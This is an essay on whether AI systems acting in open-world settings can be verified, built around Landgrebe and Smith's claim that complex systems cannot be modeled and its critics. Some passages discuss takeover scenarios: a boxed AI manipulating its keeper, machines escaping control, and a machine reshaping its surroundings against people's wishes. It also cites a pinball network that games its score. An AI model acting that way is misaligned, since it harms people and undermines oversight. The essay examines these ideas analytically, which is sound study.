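# If Open-World Systems Resist Modeling, Can AI Behavior Still Be Verified?

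## What do the authors say cannot be modeled, and why?

Verification means establishing that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers verify bridges, aircraft and computer programs. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts, its surroundings change in response, which makes verification difficult in a way that is only a mild problem for bridges. Engineers may understand the system completely and still know very little about its surroundings.

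The maker of a driverless car has its whole program, including the neural network, which is in effect a very long equation whose millions of numbers a computer has adjusted to fit example data. Unless somebody builds in randomness, the same camera images will always produce the same steering command. But no one has equations for everything that can happen on the street. A child may run after a ball between two parked vans, or a cyclist may wave the car on and then change her mind. A rental firm may introduce a kind of scooter that nobody had seen when the engineers trained the network. Other drivers may learn that the car always gives way and begin to cut in front of it. A program that trades shares faces the same problem, except that other traders are deliberately looking for its habits. Can anyone establish in advance that such a machine will behave acceptably?

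Predicting the car means stating what it will do, either exactly or as a probability. Verifying it means establishing, by proof or by evidence, that it meets a requirement; "formal verification" means by proof. The specification is the precise statement of that requirement, for instance that the car never exceeds 30 kilometers an hour outside a school. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, such as carrying passengers by day in one city. The street is an open world, meaning that nobody can list its possible situations in advance and that they may change in kind over time.

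In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that mathematics will never capture open-world environments or the human brain, and that human-level AI is therefore impossible. Landgrebe is a scientist who founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Smith is a philosopher known for his work on ontology, the systematic classification of what exists. They are arguing against the fear of superintelligent machines, but they also discuss driverless cars. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes a passage where they require such cars to have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof" and add that nobody can attain it where complex systems are involved.

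### The argument

Landgrebe and Smith define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as intelligent as humans, or that copes about as well as they do with the problems of the world around them. Their argument, somewhat condensed, is as follows.

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, that is, to write a program that reproduces the behavior of the brain and nervous system.
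3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model from which they can predict the system's behavior.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can emulate it in software (from 3, 4 and 5).
7. Therefore an AGI is impossible (from 1, 2 and 6).

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the "Singularity", the imagined moment when machines begin to build ever more intelligent machines and escape human control, cannot happen. The first such machine would have to engineer a successor more intelligent than itself, and in the early stages it would have to persuade people to help. Only an AGI could do that, they reason, and since they hold that AGI is impossible, they advise worried readers to relax.

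The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is also the broadest premise because it covers all complex systems, including brains. If it is true, the engineers of the driverless car have no adequate model of the street, regardless of the prospects for AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" mainly to mean ruled out by mathematics itself, which they distinguish from what present technology cannot do and what the laws of physics forbid. They compare an AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They think that overcoming this limit with a new mathematics of complex systems would take discoveries more far-reaching than the differential calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no such advance will come.

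In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) made an earlier, narrower version of this argument, based on conversation. They argued that an AGI would have to master dialogue, but that no mathematical model exists for how people behave in dialogue, so no program can implement one and there can be no AGI. They thought this was partly because the data would always be inadequate. Human conversation varies as widely as human culture, and speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid, so no collection of recorded talk would be large or complete enough to learn from. The book keeps the claims about language but rests them on a general theory of complex systems, which extends the argument to streets and markets.

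Landgrebe and Smith keep the structure of their core argument in later versions. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), they add a chapter on the status of physics and material on practical know-how, as opposed to knowledge of facts, and propose renaming "AI ethics" the "ethics of human uses of AI". They published a short restatement, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, in October 2026. There they are more explicit than in the book's introduction about what they do and do not claim, and they base the formal argument on one property of complex systems, non-ergodicity.

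### Logic systems and complex systems

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith call the required kind of model "adequate and synoptic". A synoptic model covers the whole system, and an adequate one predicts accurately enough for the task at hand. The standard therefore depends on the task, and they set it high for emulating human intelligence. They say that plain English is enough to describe how a parrot forages and that explaining it takes something more, but that predicting it takes a causal model in mathematical form.

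They accept that partial models exist and are useful. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, liken a computer's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partly imitates the actual weather. The book also allows exceptions in biology, including models of some features of infectious diseases and of how antibiotics act in the body. The 2026 restatement describes a large language model as a partial model of this sort, one that captures mostly correct syntax and that a computer can run without difficulty. Premise 4 excludes only a model of a system's total behavior.

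Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with logic systems, whose behavior people can predict "almost exactly" by logic and mathematics. A logic system has none of the seven properties described below, and any one of them is enough to make a system complex. Size does not make a system complex. A translation program with hundreds of millions of parameters is complicated but still a logic system, because those parameters determine what it does. Landgrebe and Smith put all machines in this class. Natural systems mostly fall outside it, though the solar system comes close if one considers only gravity.

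The authors use a nuclear reactor to illustrate the border between logic systems and complex systems. In normal operation it is a logic system, because engineers designed it from equations and it behaves as the equations predict. When it gets out of control, it becomes a complex system. This is slightly at odds with the claim that every machine is a logic system, since the vessel, fuel and pumps are the same before and after. The natural reading is that a machine is a logic system only within certain operating conditions, and that the predictions no longer apply outside them.

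### The seven properties

The makeup of a complex system changes over time. Parts come and go, the boundary moves, and sometimes a new kind of part appears and affects the others in new ways. Within a few years, for example, a shopping street can lose its video shop and gain parcel lockers and electric scooters.

The interactions in such a system also depend on what the elements are. Under Newton's law of gravity, the pull between two planets depends only on their masses and positions. In a restaurant, what happens when someone calls out an order depends on whether that person is a guest, the cook or the owner. People's roles can also change, for example from waiter to owner within a year.

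Landgrebe and Smith hold that there is no exact mathematical account of how overlaid forces work together in a complex system. An astronomer can compute an orbit from gravity alone, but all four basic forces of physics act in a candle flame. Gravity makes the hot gas rise, electromagnetic forces between molecules govern the burning, and the strong and weak forces act inside the atomic nuclei.

Such a system is also driven, which means that energy from outside keeps it from settling down. Soup churns as long as the stove is on, but once off the heat it cools to the temperature of the kitchen, and then very little happens. Living bodies and cities keep receiving energy from outside.

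Dependence on context is another obstacle to modeling. A flash of the headlights can mean "after you" at a junction and "move over" on a motorway. The boundary between the system and its context also shifts. For example, when a football match ends, the crowd in the stadium becomes part of the traffic.

Chaos, in the technical sense, is the growth of small differences into large ones. Two leaves that fall side by side into a stream may end up on opposite banks, even though both follow the same physical laws and neither moves at random.

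A process is ergodic if its average over one long history equals the average over all the states it can be in. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a bottle of water at rest. Over a long enough time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so we can learn about all of them by following one for long enough. If someone heats or shakes the bottle, this no longer holds and the process becomes non-ergodic.

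Their other example is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing wins about half the rounds, so her wealth typically changes by a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5 percent. If everyone starts with $100, the average after a hundred rounds is about $13,000, because a few players become very rich, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has about 50 cents. The average is therefore a poor guide to what happens to any one player. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this gamble is easy to model, but warn against inferring that real non-ergodic processes, which lack its recurring pattern, are easy too.

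The consequence for AI lies in how developers judge a trained model. They measure its average error on n examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the right answer and ℓ the penalty for a wrong one. They then treat this number as an estimate of R(f), the expected penalty on the inputs that the model will meet in use. The estimate is sound if the examples and the later inputs come from the same fixed distribution. In a non-ergodic world, Landgrebe and Smith argue, they do not: what the model meets in use always includes something that the training distribution did not cover. A small measured error then guarantees nothing about the future. Engineers know the mismatch as distribution shift, and for the driverless car the new scooter is a simple case of it.

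*Certifiable AI* (Landgrebe, 2022) gives the most compact argument that mathematics cannot model such systems. A model in the tradition of Newton begins with a phase space, the set of all states that the system can be in. A pendulum's state is described by two numbers, its angle and its speed, and the equations determine how one state leads to the next. This method requires the list of quantities to stay the same. When a system acquires parts of a new kind, the list grows, and equations written for the old quantities do not include the new ones. Landgrebe grants that neural networks are less restrictive than Newton's equations, because the interactions between their variables need not be uniform. But the networks must still be differentiable (smooth enough for calculus to apply), and the influence of one thing on another must fade in a regular way with distance and time. He concludes that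 neural networks cannot capture changes in phase space, non-ergodic behavior or dependence on context.

### The separate argument from non-computability

On the same page of *Certifiable AI*, which mainly proposes that engineers certify AI systems by specification and testing, Landgrebe adds a different kind of argument when he points out that there are more functions than programs.

A program is a finite string of symbols, so in principle all programs could be put in a numbered list. Functions cannot all be listed this way, even if we include only those that answer yes or no for each whole number. Given any list of such functions, we can construct a function that gives the opposite answer to the first function for the number 1, the opposite answer to the second for the number 2, and so on. This new function differs from every function on the list, so the list is incomplete. There are ℵ₀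 programs and 2^ℵ₀ functions, which is a larger infinity, so almost all functions have no program that computes them.

Some of these are functions that people would like to compute. The best known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can do this correctly in every case, and problems of this kind are called undecidable. *Random thoughts about Complexity, Data and Models* (2020) states more generally that some well-defined problems have no algorithmic solution. Landgrebe and Smith also use the halting problem as one illustration of what they mean by mathematical impossibility, but, as Rapaport objects, they have no comparable proof for premise 4.

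The two lines of thought are separate, though both conclude that there is something a computer cannot do. Counting functions does not show that no program could compute the behavior of the weather or a brain. The 2026 restatement disclaims that idea: "We do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". It argues instead that nobody can come to know those dynamics.

The remark is part of a reply to David Deutsch, the physicist who conjectured that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right, and the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the conjecture is unproven, and that even if it is true, the simulation would need inputs that nobody can supply. One would have to write down the law governing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, measure their initial state, and do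 the same for the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history and would not predict the open environment around it.

The arguments therefore support different conclusions about different parts of the driverless car's situation. The argument from complexity limits what anyone can know about the car's surroundings, but it leaves the program's response to any given input as predictable as before. Undecidability applies to programs, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves classify as logic systems, and it would remain even if the street were empty and every fact about it were recorded. It means that no single algorithm can answer certain questions about all programs, which does not rule out answering them about the car's program.

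## If the argument is right, is AI nothing to fear?

Landgrebe and Smith subtitled their book *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. They reason that if nobody can build an AGI, nobody has to worry about one taking over. But their premise, that nobody can model a complex system well enough for engineering, also applies to the settings where companies already use AI, so it can be a reason for concern about those uses.

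1. AI systems in use act on complex systems, such as streets, markets and conversations.
2. Whether such an AI system is safe depends on the effects of its actions there.
3. To verify that those effects will be acceptable, engineers need an adequate model of the complex system on which the AI acts.
4. Nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can verify that the AI system is safe.

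Premise 4 comes from Landgrebe and Smith. Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny for a driverless car, since whether a turn of the wheel is safe depends on who is in the car's path. Premise 3 is the most open to doubt. Landgrebe and Smith assume that emulation requires a predictive model, and premise 3 extends that assumption to verification.

The conclusion does not show that AI will cause harm, since a system that nobody can verify may never hurt anyone. It is also consistent with Landgrebe and Smith's view of AGI, because it could both be true that no machine will ever take over and that nobody can vouch for the machines on the road. The argument applies to simple AI too, since a crude trading program acts on a market just as a sophisticated one does.

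*Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous entry in a contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, states the reversal outright. The reviewer suggests, half in jest, that the hidden lesson of Landgrebe and Smith's book is that AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) is impossible, not AI itself. The reviewer says that people build things they do not understand all the time, and that intelligent systems will "forever defy attempts at formal safety guarantees". This version places the complexity inside the AI, whereas the numbered argument places it in the surroundings and would therefore apply even to a machine simple enough to read line by line. The reviewer spends only a paragraph on the idea, then warns against stringing together so many propositions with uneven support. That warning also applies to the reversal, which can be no stronger than premise 4.

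Landgrebe and Smith come close to the reversal themselves, applying it to one product. They demand proof-like reliability of driverless cars and deny that anyone can attain it where complex systems are involved.

### The machine and its surroundings

An obvious reply is that the car's computer is a logic system, and that people can predict logic systems. To see how far this helps, let s be the state of the street, o what the cameras show of it and a the car's action. Then

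aₜ = f(oₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ),

where f is the car's program, g is the way the street responds and w stands for everything else that happens. The engineers know f down to the last digit. But whether a journey is safe depends on the whole sequence of states, and that depends on g, which nobody has if premise 4 is true. The ignorance also spreads back into the car. Its next camera image comes from the next state of the street, so after a few steps nobody can say what the car itself will do, even though it follows a fixed rule.

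Suppose a car's rule is to brake hard whenever an object appears within 20 meters. The braking is easy to predict, but whether it saves a child or causes a collision with the van behind depends on the child and the van. Landgrebe and Smith count a system as complex if it has any one of their seven properties. By that test, the car and the street together form a complex system even if the car alone does not.

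Walid Saba (2022), an AI researcher, draws out a further consequence in a review of the book. The surroundings for which engineers train a machine depend partly on the machine. Once many driverless cars are on the road, their collective behavior may change how everyone drives, so no quantity of earlier data can be enough. In terms of the expected penalty R(f), the average is no longer over a fixed distribution D of inputs and right answers but over one that depends on the program:

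R(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D(f) [ℓ(f(x), y)].

Data from before the launch come from a street without these cars. If the engineers collect new data and retrain, they get a new f, and with it a new D(f). The process may settle after a few rounds, but nothing guarantees it.

Knowing f is still quite useful, because some requirements concern only what the machine does with a given input. But most of what people mean by a safe car involves more than that, so the reply fails as a general answer.

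### Machines built without a predictive model

The reply has another difficulty, which concerns only the machine. In a 2024 response to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith say that engineers can build an artifact to given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behavior. Engineers build trained neural networks without such a model. They choose a design and a body of data, let an optimization procedure adjust the parameters, and test the result. Landgrebe and Smith know this, and in the same response they quote Landgrebe's comparison of the method to alchemy.

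A finished network is an equation that gives the output for any input, which is why they class it as a logic system. One could therefore call the network its own model, but only in the sense that people can run it and see what it does, without knowing in advance which inputs will give a bad result. In *Certifiable AI*, Landgrebe himself lists "unpredictable behavior" among the defects of such networks. Among his examples is an image classifier that had learned to recognize horses from notes printed on the pictures, and called a car a horse when researchers moved the notes to a picture of a car. Another network, playing virtual pinball, scored without end by nudging the table, which would make a real machine tilt, and never used the flippers. In a third example, researchers found a single faint pattern that, when added to many different pictures, made a classifier take a sock for an elephant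 and a whale for a bird. All these networks did what their equations determined, and people discovered the behavior by probing them.

The 2024 reply also contains a remark that is hard to reconcile with the demand for a predictive model. Landgrebe and Smith write that there must be a way to test a machine, but that it need not be mathematical. Their example is the tire, because they hold that no mathematical model describes how friction slows a car or an aircraft. They add that a machine does not always behave as intended.

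If a braking test on a wet track can stand in for a model of friction, the lack of a model does not by itself prevent verification, and premise 3 of the reversal is too strong. If it cannot, tires are not properly engineered, which nobody believes. The most charitable reading of the premise is that engineers need a model of the main behavior and may fill the gaps with tests. This works for tires because rubber on wet tarmac will behave next year much as it does today, but Landgrebe and Smith deny that the same is true of a street.

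Saba also objects that people can build systems they cannot model, such as LISP programs that rewrite their own behavior while running. He uses this to argue against the claim that AGI is impossible, since people may be able to build it without a model of the mind. This is not reassuring for safety, because it implies that people could have very capable machines without knowing how to verify their behavior.

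### Certifying what nobody can explain

Landgrebe makes the most practical concession in *Certifiable AI*, where he proposes certifying AI systems, as authorities certify aircraft and medical devices, instead of trying to explain them. By explaining a system, he means giving a causal account of how it gets from input to output, as Maxwell's equations do for electric and magnetic fields. He holds that nobody can do this for a neural network because it has too many interacting terms for a person to grasp. He argues that the methods researchers present as "explainable AI" give only interpretations, which are narratives that help users feel that they understand.

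Aircraft suit his purpose because engineers understand them unevenly. They can model many of the parts very well, but in his view they cannot model exactly how lift works. They specify what the aircraft must do, test it, and set the conditions under which it may take off, fly and land. For AI he wants written requirements covering behavior, security, reliability and several other qualities. He also wants designers to split a task into a chain of steps. Some of these may be neural networks, but the critical ones at the end should be what he calls deterministic, by which he means that they follow explicit rules. (A trained network with no built-in randomness also gives the same output every time. What the explicit rules add is that people can read them.)

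His worked example is a chatbot for the customers of an electricity company. Suppose a customer writes, "I hereby request a contract revocation."

1. Software that may include neural networks translates the sentence into a set of logical formulas, Φ.
2. A theorem prover, a program that draws exact logical inferences, checks Φ against a list of things that customers typically want, each written as a formula γ. The list includes rules for synonyms, so that "ask", "solicit" and "demand" all count as requesting. If γ follows logically from Φ, written Φ ⊢ γ, the prover has identified what the customer wants.
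3. A rules engine, a program that executes if-then rules, carries out the operation that goes with γ, which here means canceling the contract. If the software could not assign a formula to the sentence, the engine passes it to a human employee.

Landgrebe says that the theorem prover and the rules engine act as a filter, which guarantees that testers can certify the whole chain against its specification. He adds that the guarantee holds only if the translation from language into logic is correct.

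The translation into formulas is the weak point. Suppose a customer writes, "Before I request a revocation, what would it cost me?" If the translation drops the word "before", the prover receives a request for revocation. It validly infers that the customer wants to revoke, and the engine cancels the contract. The employee never sees the message, because she gets only the sentences that have no formula, and this one has a wrong formula.

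Landgrebe expects the translations to be correct because they too contain deterministic components. But a translator that follows fixed rules may make the same mistake every time. Landgrebe himself argues, with Smith, that human conversation has no adequate model, and they say in the 2024 reply that after only a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. If that rules out a model of conversation, it is hard to see how anyone could show that the translation will be correct for whatever customers may write.

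The list of synonyms has a similar problem. In Landgrebe's example, one rule treats "suspension" as a synonym of "revocation". Even if the translation were perfect, a customer who asked to suspend her contract for a winter abroad would lose it, unless the company treats the two requests alike. Testers might well catch this, but only if one of them thought to test for it. Landgrebe describes prior knowledge as propositions that people know with certainty, and a list of what customers mean by their words is not that kind of knowledge.

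The design does limit the engine to the operations on its list, whatever the customer writes. The engine may cancel the wrong contract, but it cannot give a refund if no rule provides for one, and establishing this requires no model of the customer. Landgrebe acknowledges that such hybrids are much less flexible than purely statistical models and says that the choice depends on the requirements.

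### Coping and verifying

The chatbot can be useful without understanding every customer, which bears on a dispute about what it means to cope with a complex system. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Jonathan Simon (2024), a philosopher at the University of Montreal, reconstructs one of Landgrebe and Smith's arguments. It starts from the premises that humans cope with the complex systems around them and that nobody can compute adequate models of those systems. It concludes that the brain is not a computer, because if it were, it could cope only by computing such models.

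Simon objects that "cope" has two possible meanings here, and that the premises are not all true under either one. If coping means doing as well as someone who had adequate models, humans do not cope, as hurricanes and stock market crashes show. If it means something less demanding, such as getting by tolerably well, humans do cope, but imperfect models are enough for that, and a computer can have those.

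The equations for several bodies pulling on one another generally have no exact solution, and their motion can be chaotic. Simon uses two NASA missions to illustrate what approximation can still do. One spacecraft collected samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought them back to Earth, and another deliberately changed an asteroid's path by hitting it at 14,000 miles an hour. He grants that harder cases exist, since even NASA cannot predict the weather a month ahead or consistently beat the stock market.

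Landgrebe and Smith answer "Very well. We agree", but say that the argument is Simon's, not theirs, though he traces it to an article they published in 2021. They also write that its first premise is false, which must be a slip, since that premise is their own claim that some complex systems have no adequate model. They maintain that humans evolved to cope with a varied and changing world and that the brain is not any sort of computer. None of this answers the point about imperfect models.

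The same dilemma arises for "verify". If verifying a machine means having the assurance that a complete model of its surroundings would give, nobody has ever verified an aircraft or a medicine, and the reversal proves a limit that engineers have long worked under. If it means something less, the lack of a complete model does not show that verification is impossible, though somebody still has to say which imperfect model is good enough for which requirement.

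Landgrebe and Smith's own definition allows this. In the passage Simon quotes, an approximate model counts as adequate if its errors don't affect whether the artifact meets the requirements. A model of a car's brakes and tires may therefore be adequate for the requirement that the car stop within 40 meters on a dry road, even though the model includes no pedestrians. The same model would be useless for the requirement that the car never frighten anyone. So premise 4 needs checking against each requirement and cannot be applied to the street as a whole.

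We can observe coping afterward, by seeing who has survived, whereas engineers verify a machine before they release it. A long record of coping is evidence about the next year only if that year resembles the previous ones, which Landgrebe and Smith say we may not assume. The dilemma therefore shows that the reversal fails as it stands, but not that any particular machine has been verified.

Rapaport makes a related objection, that by "adequate" Landgrebe and Smith really mean "perfect". He points out that people are imperfect drivers, and argues that driverless cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total, even if some are of a kind that humans do not have. Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument does not depend on perfection, because nobody knows how to emulate even a foraging parrot at any level of exactness. This may be a good answer about brains, but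 it is less convincing about cars, where they did ask for something like proof and where people already accept a certain rate of accidents.

### New problems and unfamiliar roads

Landgrebe and Smith's reassurance also depends on their claim that machines cannot deal with novelty. In the 2024 reply, they say that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, cannot solve new kinds of problems, and that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material.

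This had stopped being true for mathematics by July 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The problem setters had solutions, but the problems were new, so the systems could not have learned the answers in training. The result also counts against the premise that human-level intelligence requires emulating the brain, at least for this kind of work, since nobody had to model a mathematician's brain first.

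Landgrebe and Smith could appeal to their definition of intelligence, which they take from the philosopher Max Scheler. It requires an organism to respond to a new situation suitably, suddenly and without trial and error. This excludes a program that finds a proof after many failed attempts, but it also excludes much of human mathematics. In any case, a machine's effects on the world do not depend on whether it meets Scheler's definition.

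Their better defense is that solving a mathematical problem differs from driving on a street. The problem does not change while someone works on it, the rules of inference stay the same, and the answer can be checked. A driver has none of these advantages, and driverless cars accordingly have a mixed record. The driverless-taxi company Waymo has published comparisons in which its cars were involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But in August 2023 a car run by Cruise, then a rival company, drove into a construction zone in San Francisco and got stuck in wet concrete.

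Waymo's comparisons are hard to reconcile with the view that machines cannot cope with an open world, if coping means doing about as well as people. But a good average does not rule out strange failures in unusual situations, such as the one in the construction zone. So this evidence weakens the conclusion that there will be no AGI much more than it weakens premise 4. This is the worse combination for the reversal, because machines that can do more also have more effects to verify.

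### Accepting the limits and still seeing danger

Ragnar Fjelland, an emeritus professor at the University of Bergen, accepts the whole argument against AGI but rejects the conclusion that AI is nothing to fear. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, Fjelland (2024) recommends that Landgrebe and Smith change the title of their book and remove the subtitle and the last page. His reason is technology's effect on the people who use it, not verification. He worries especially about what he calls the degeneration effect, the decay of skills that people no longer practice.

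He takes two of his examples from the writer Nicholas Carr. On a flight from Newark to Buffalo, the autopilot disengaged when the plane was close to stalling, as its designers intended. The captain reacted quickly but pulled the control toward him when he should have pushed it away, and everyone on board died. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* navigated by false positions for about thirty hours after its satellite antenna came loose. An officer failed to see an expected buoy but did not report this because he trusted the system, and the ship ran onto a sandbar.

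Landgrebe and Smith concede in reply that people lose skills such as reading maps. But they say that their book is about whether anyone can create intelligence and that they prefer to leave cultural criticism to others. They add that most people have always behaved in stereotyped ways and have merely moved "from the rosary to the iPhone".

Fjelland's examples matter for verification, though he does not draw the connection. Designers often count on a person to take over when the machine reaches its limits. In Landgrebe's chatbot, for instance, an employee handles the sentences the software cannot translate. If years of working with the machine make that person worse at the job, a test of the pair on the first day is weak evidence of how they will do in the tenth year.

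Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety researcher, and his mentor, the philosopher Forrest Landry, go much further. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Ellen makes the same comparison, but for *safe* AGI. He assumes that AGI is possible and defines it as learning machinery that can maintain and replace its own parts without human help. He argues that to stay safe, such machinery would have to keep sensing its surroundings, simulating the effects of its actions, comparing the results with its goals and correcting the differences. It could do each of these only partly, because it could track only a tiny share of its physical effects, and the effects it missed would add up from one step to the next.

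He also thinks that, over time, selection will favor parts whose side effects help keep such parts in existence. Hardware works best under different temperatures, pressures and chemical conditions than human bodies do, so the machinery would gradually make the planet unlivable for people, whatever goals its makers gave it.

The weaker conclusion here is that nobody can guarantee that the risk of extinction is below any reasonable level, which is the reversal applied to the most powerful AI imaginable. The much stronger one is that extinction is certain in the long run. The inability to control every effect does not establish either conclusion, because the uncontrolled effects might be harmless or cancel out. Ellen acknowledges that the real question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. One critic of his argument objected that individuals and societies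 often resist strong incentives for generations, citing the sacred cows of India. Ellen replied that analogies with human society leave out essential parts of the argument.

There is also no proof so far. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, which describes a project that Ellen leads and Landry advises, says that nobody has yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that derives the result from sound empirical premises. The project was an attempt to find one. This lack of a proof is a fair parallel to the complaint that Landgrebe and Smith assert a mathematical impossibility without proving it.

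### Chaos limits the machine as well

If nobody can predict complex systems, a superintelligent machine cannot either, which removes some of the more extravagant dangers. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, starts from a story told among people who worry about AI. A machine locked in a box says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends with the machine destroying humanity. Heninger and Johnson call the story ridiculous because the chain will include a chaotic process somewhere that no intelligence can predict.

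The reason is the way errors grow. In a chaotic system a small initial error δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(t/τ),

where τ, the Lyapunov time, is the time in which the error grows by a factor of about 2.7. If a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, it remains useful for a time

T ≈ τ ln(Δ/δ₀).

Better measurement helps very little because the length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of precision. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only τ × ln 1000, or about 6.9τ, where τ is the Lyapunov time. AI Impacts puts the Lyapunov time for chaos in networks of neurons at typically less than a second. Where a brain behaves chaotically, a scan a thousand times more precise would therefore extend the forecast by less than seven seconds. A machine could not manipulate someone by simulating that person's brain and trying out sentences on it until one worked.

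Heninger and Johnson compare three games. Almost everyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Computers play chess much better than people do. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns. For tasks like pinball, additional intelligence soon stops helping.

Heninger and Johnson qualify their argument. It is difficult to prove that a real system with many variables is chaotic, and the averages of a chaotic process may be predictable even when its details are not. People often predict one another fairly well. Chaos can also sometimes be removed or avoided, as when a good pinball player keeps the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. AI Impacts suggests that any planner has a reason to make the world less chaotic, because that makes planning easier, and notes that planned forests, farms and cities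 tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. A powerful machine might therefore simplify its surroundings instead of predicting them, and the people living there might object. Heninger and Johnson also think it unlikely that humans aided by narrower AI could compete effectively with a superintelligent one.

The limit therefore hinders long plans much more than quick reactions. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds if they adjust their actions every day as the uncertainty grows. A machine that observes the results of its actions can likewise correct itself without predicting far ahead. An engineer who must approve the machine before its release does not yet have those observations.

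## Do you have to predict a system to verify it?

The argument that nobody can verify an AI system in an open world depends on the premise that engineers need an adequate model of whatever the system acts on. A short calculation shows that this requirement is stronger than necessary, and shows what verification needs instead.

The logistic map is a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to each new value. Biologists have used it as a crude model of an animal population, with x as this year's population as a fraction of some maximum. A small population grows quickly, and a very large one runs out of food and crashes. If x starts at 0.3, the next three values are 0.84, 0.5376 and about 0.9943.

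A small error in x grows by a factor of about |4 − 8x| at each step. The error quadruples near 0 and 1 and shrinks near 0.5, and over a long run it doubles per step on average. Suppose one forecaster starts from 0.3 and another from 0.300001. After ten steps their values are still close, at 0.0434 and 0.0430, but after twenty steps they are 0.942 and 0.033, because twenty doublings multiply the original error of one millionth by about a million. A forecaster who measures the starting value a million times more precisely gains only about twenty more steps.

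Even so, mathematicians know how often x visits each part of the interval. For almost every starting point, the long-run share of time that x spends below a value c is

(2/π) arcsin √c.

For c = 0.1 this is about 20.5 percent, so someone who has lost track of x can still say that it will be below 0.1 about one time in five. There are exceptions, such as a starting value of 0.75, which the rule maps to itself. The map is chaotic but also ergodic, so one long history is enough to estimate the averages.

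We can also prove that x never leaves the interval. Since x(1 − x) = 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², the product is never more than 1/4, and it is never negative while x is between 0 and 1. Four times the product is therefore also between 0 and 1. This makes "x is between 0 and 1" an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The proof takes two lines and covers any number of steps.

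Chaos rules out only exact forecasts. We can still predict probabilities from the system's statistics, and we can use an invariant to verify a requirement without predicting anything.

However, the invariant may be weaker than people want. For example, no proof could establish that x never falls below 0.001, because by the same formula x spends about 2 percent of its time below that value.

### When the factor changes

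The proof works for any factor r from 0 to 4, because the next value is at most r/4 and so x stays in the interval. If someone changed r arbitrarily between 3 and 4 at every step, nobody could forecast x and the 20.5 percent figure would no longer apply, but the invariant would still hold. Proving it requires only an upper limit on r, not a model of how r behaves.

If r is 4.1 and we start from 0.5, the next value is 1.025, just outside the interval. The values after that are −0.105, −0.476, −2.88, −45.8 and −8,801, and the seventh step gives about −318 million. (For a population, the first negative number already means extinction.) The proof contained no mistake, but it assumed that r would be at most 4, which is no longer true.

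Landgrebe and Smith's argument is hardest to answer in this form. Engineers can often do without a full model, but every proof about a machine's effects assumes something about the world, even if only an upper limit, and in an open world it is unclear who can guarantee that limit.

Their seven properties differ a good deal in how much they threaten each kind of knowledge.

| Property | Exact forecast | Statistics | Invariant |
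|---|---|---|---|
| Changing makeup | Fails: the equations omit the new part | Fail: old frequencies describe the old mix | Fails if the new part breaks an assumption |
| Interactions that depend on the kind of element | Needs the kind of every element | Survive while the mix of kinds is stable | Survives if the proof covers every kind |
| Overlaid forces | Fails without a joint law | Survive if people can measure the combined effect | Survives if the combined effect has a known limit |
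| Energy from outside | Needs a forecast of the supply | Survive if the supply is steady | Survives if the supply has a known maximum |
| Dependence on context | Fails when the context changes | Fail when the context changes | Fails if the change breaks an assumption |
| Chaos | Fails beyond a short horizon | Often survive | Survives |
| Non-ergodicity | No threat by itself | Fail: one history is a poor guide to others | Survives |

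The entries are judgments about typical cases. AI Impacts warns, for instance, that the probabilities themselves might shift chaotically in a brain, in which case statistical predictions would fail too. For weather far enough ahead, however, historical averages give better forecasts than a detailed model of the atmosphere does.

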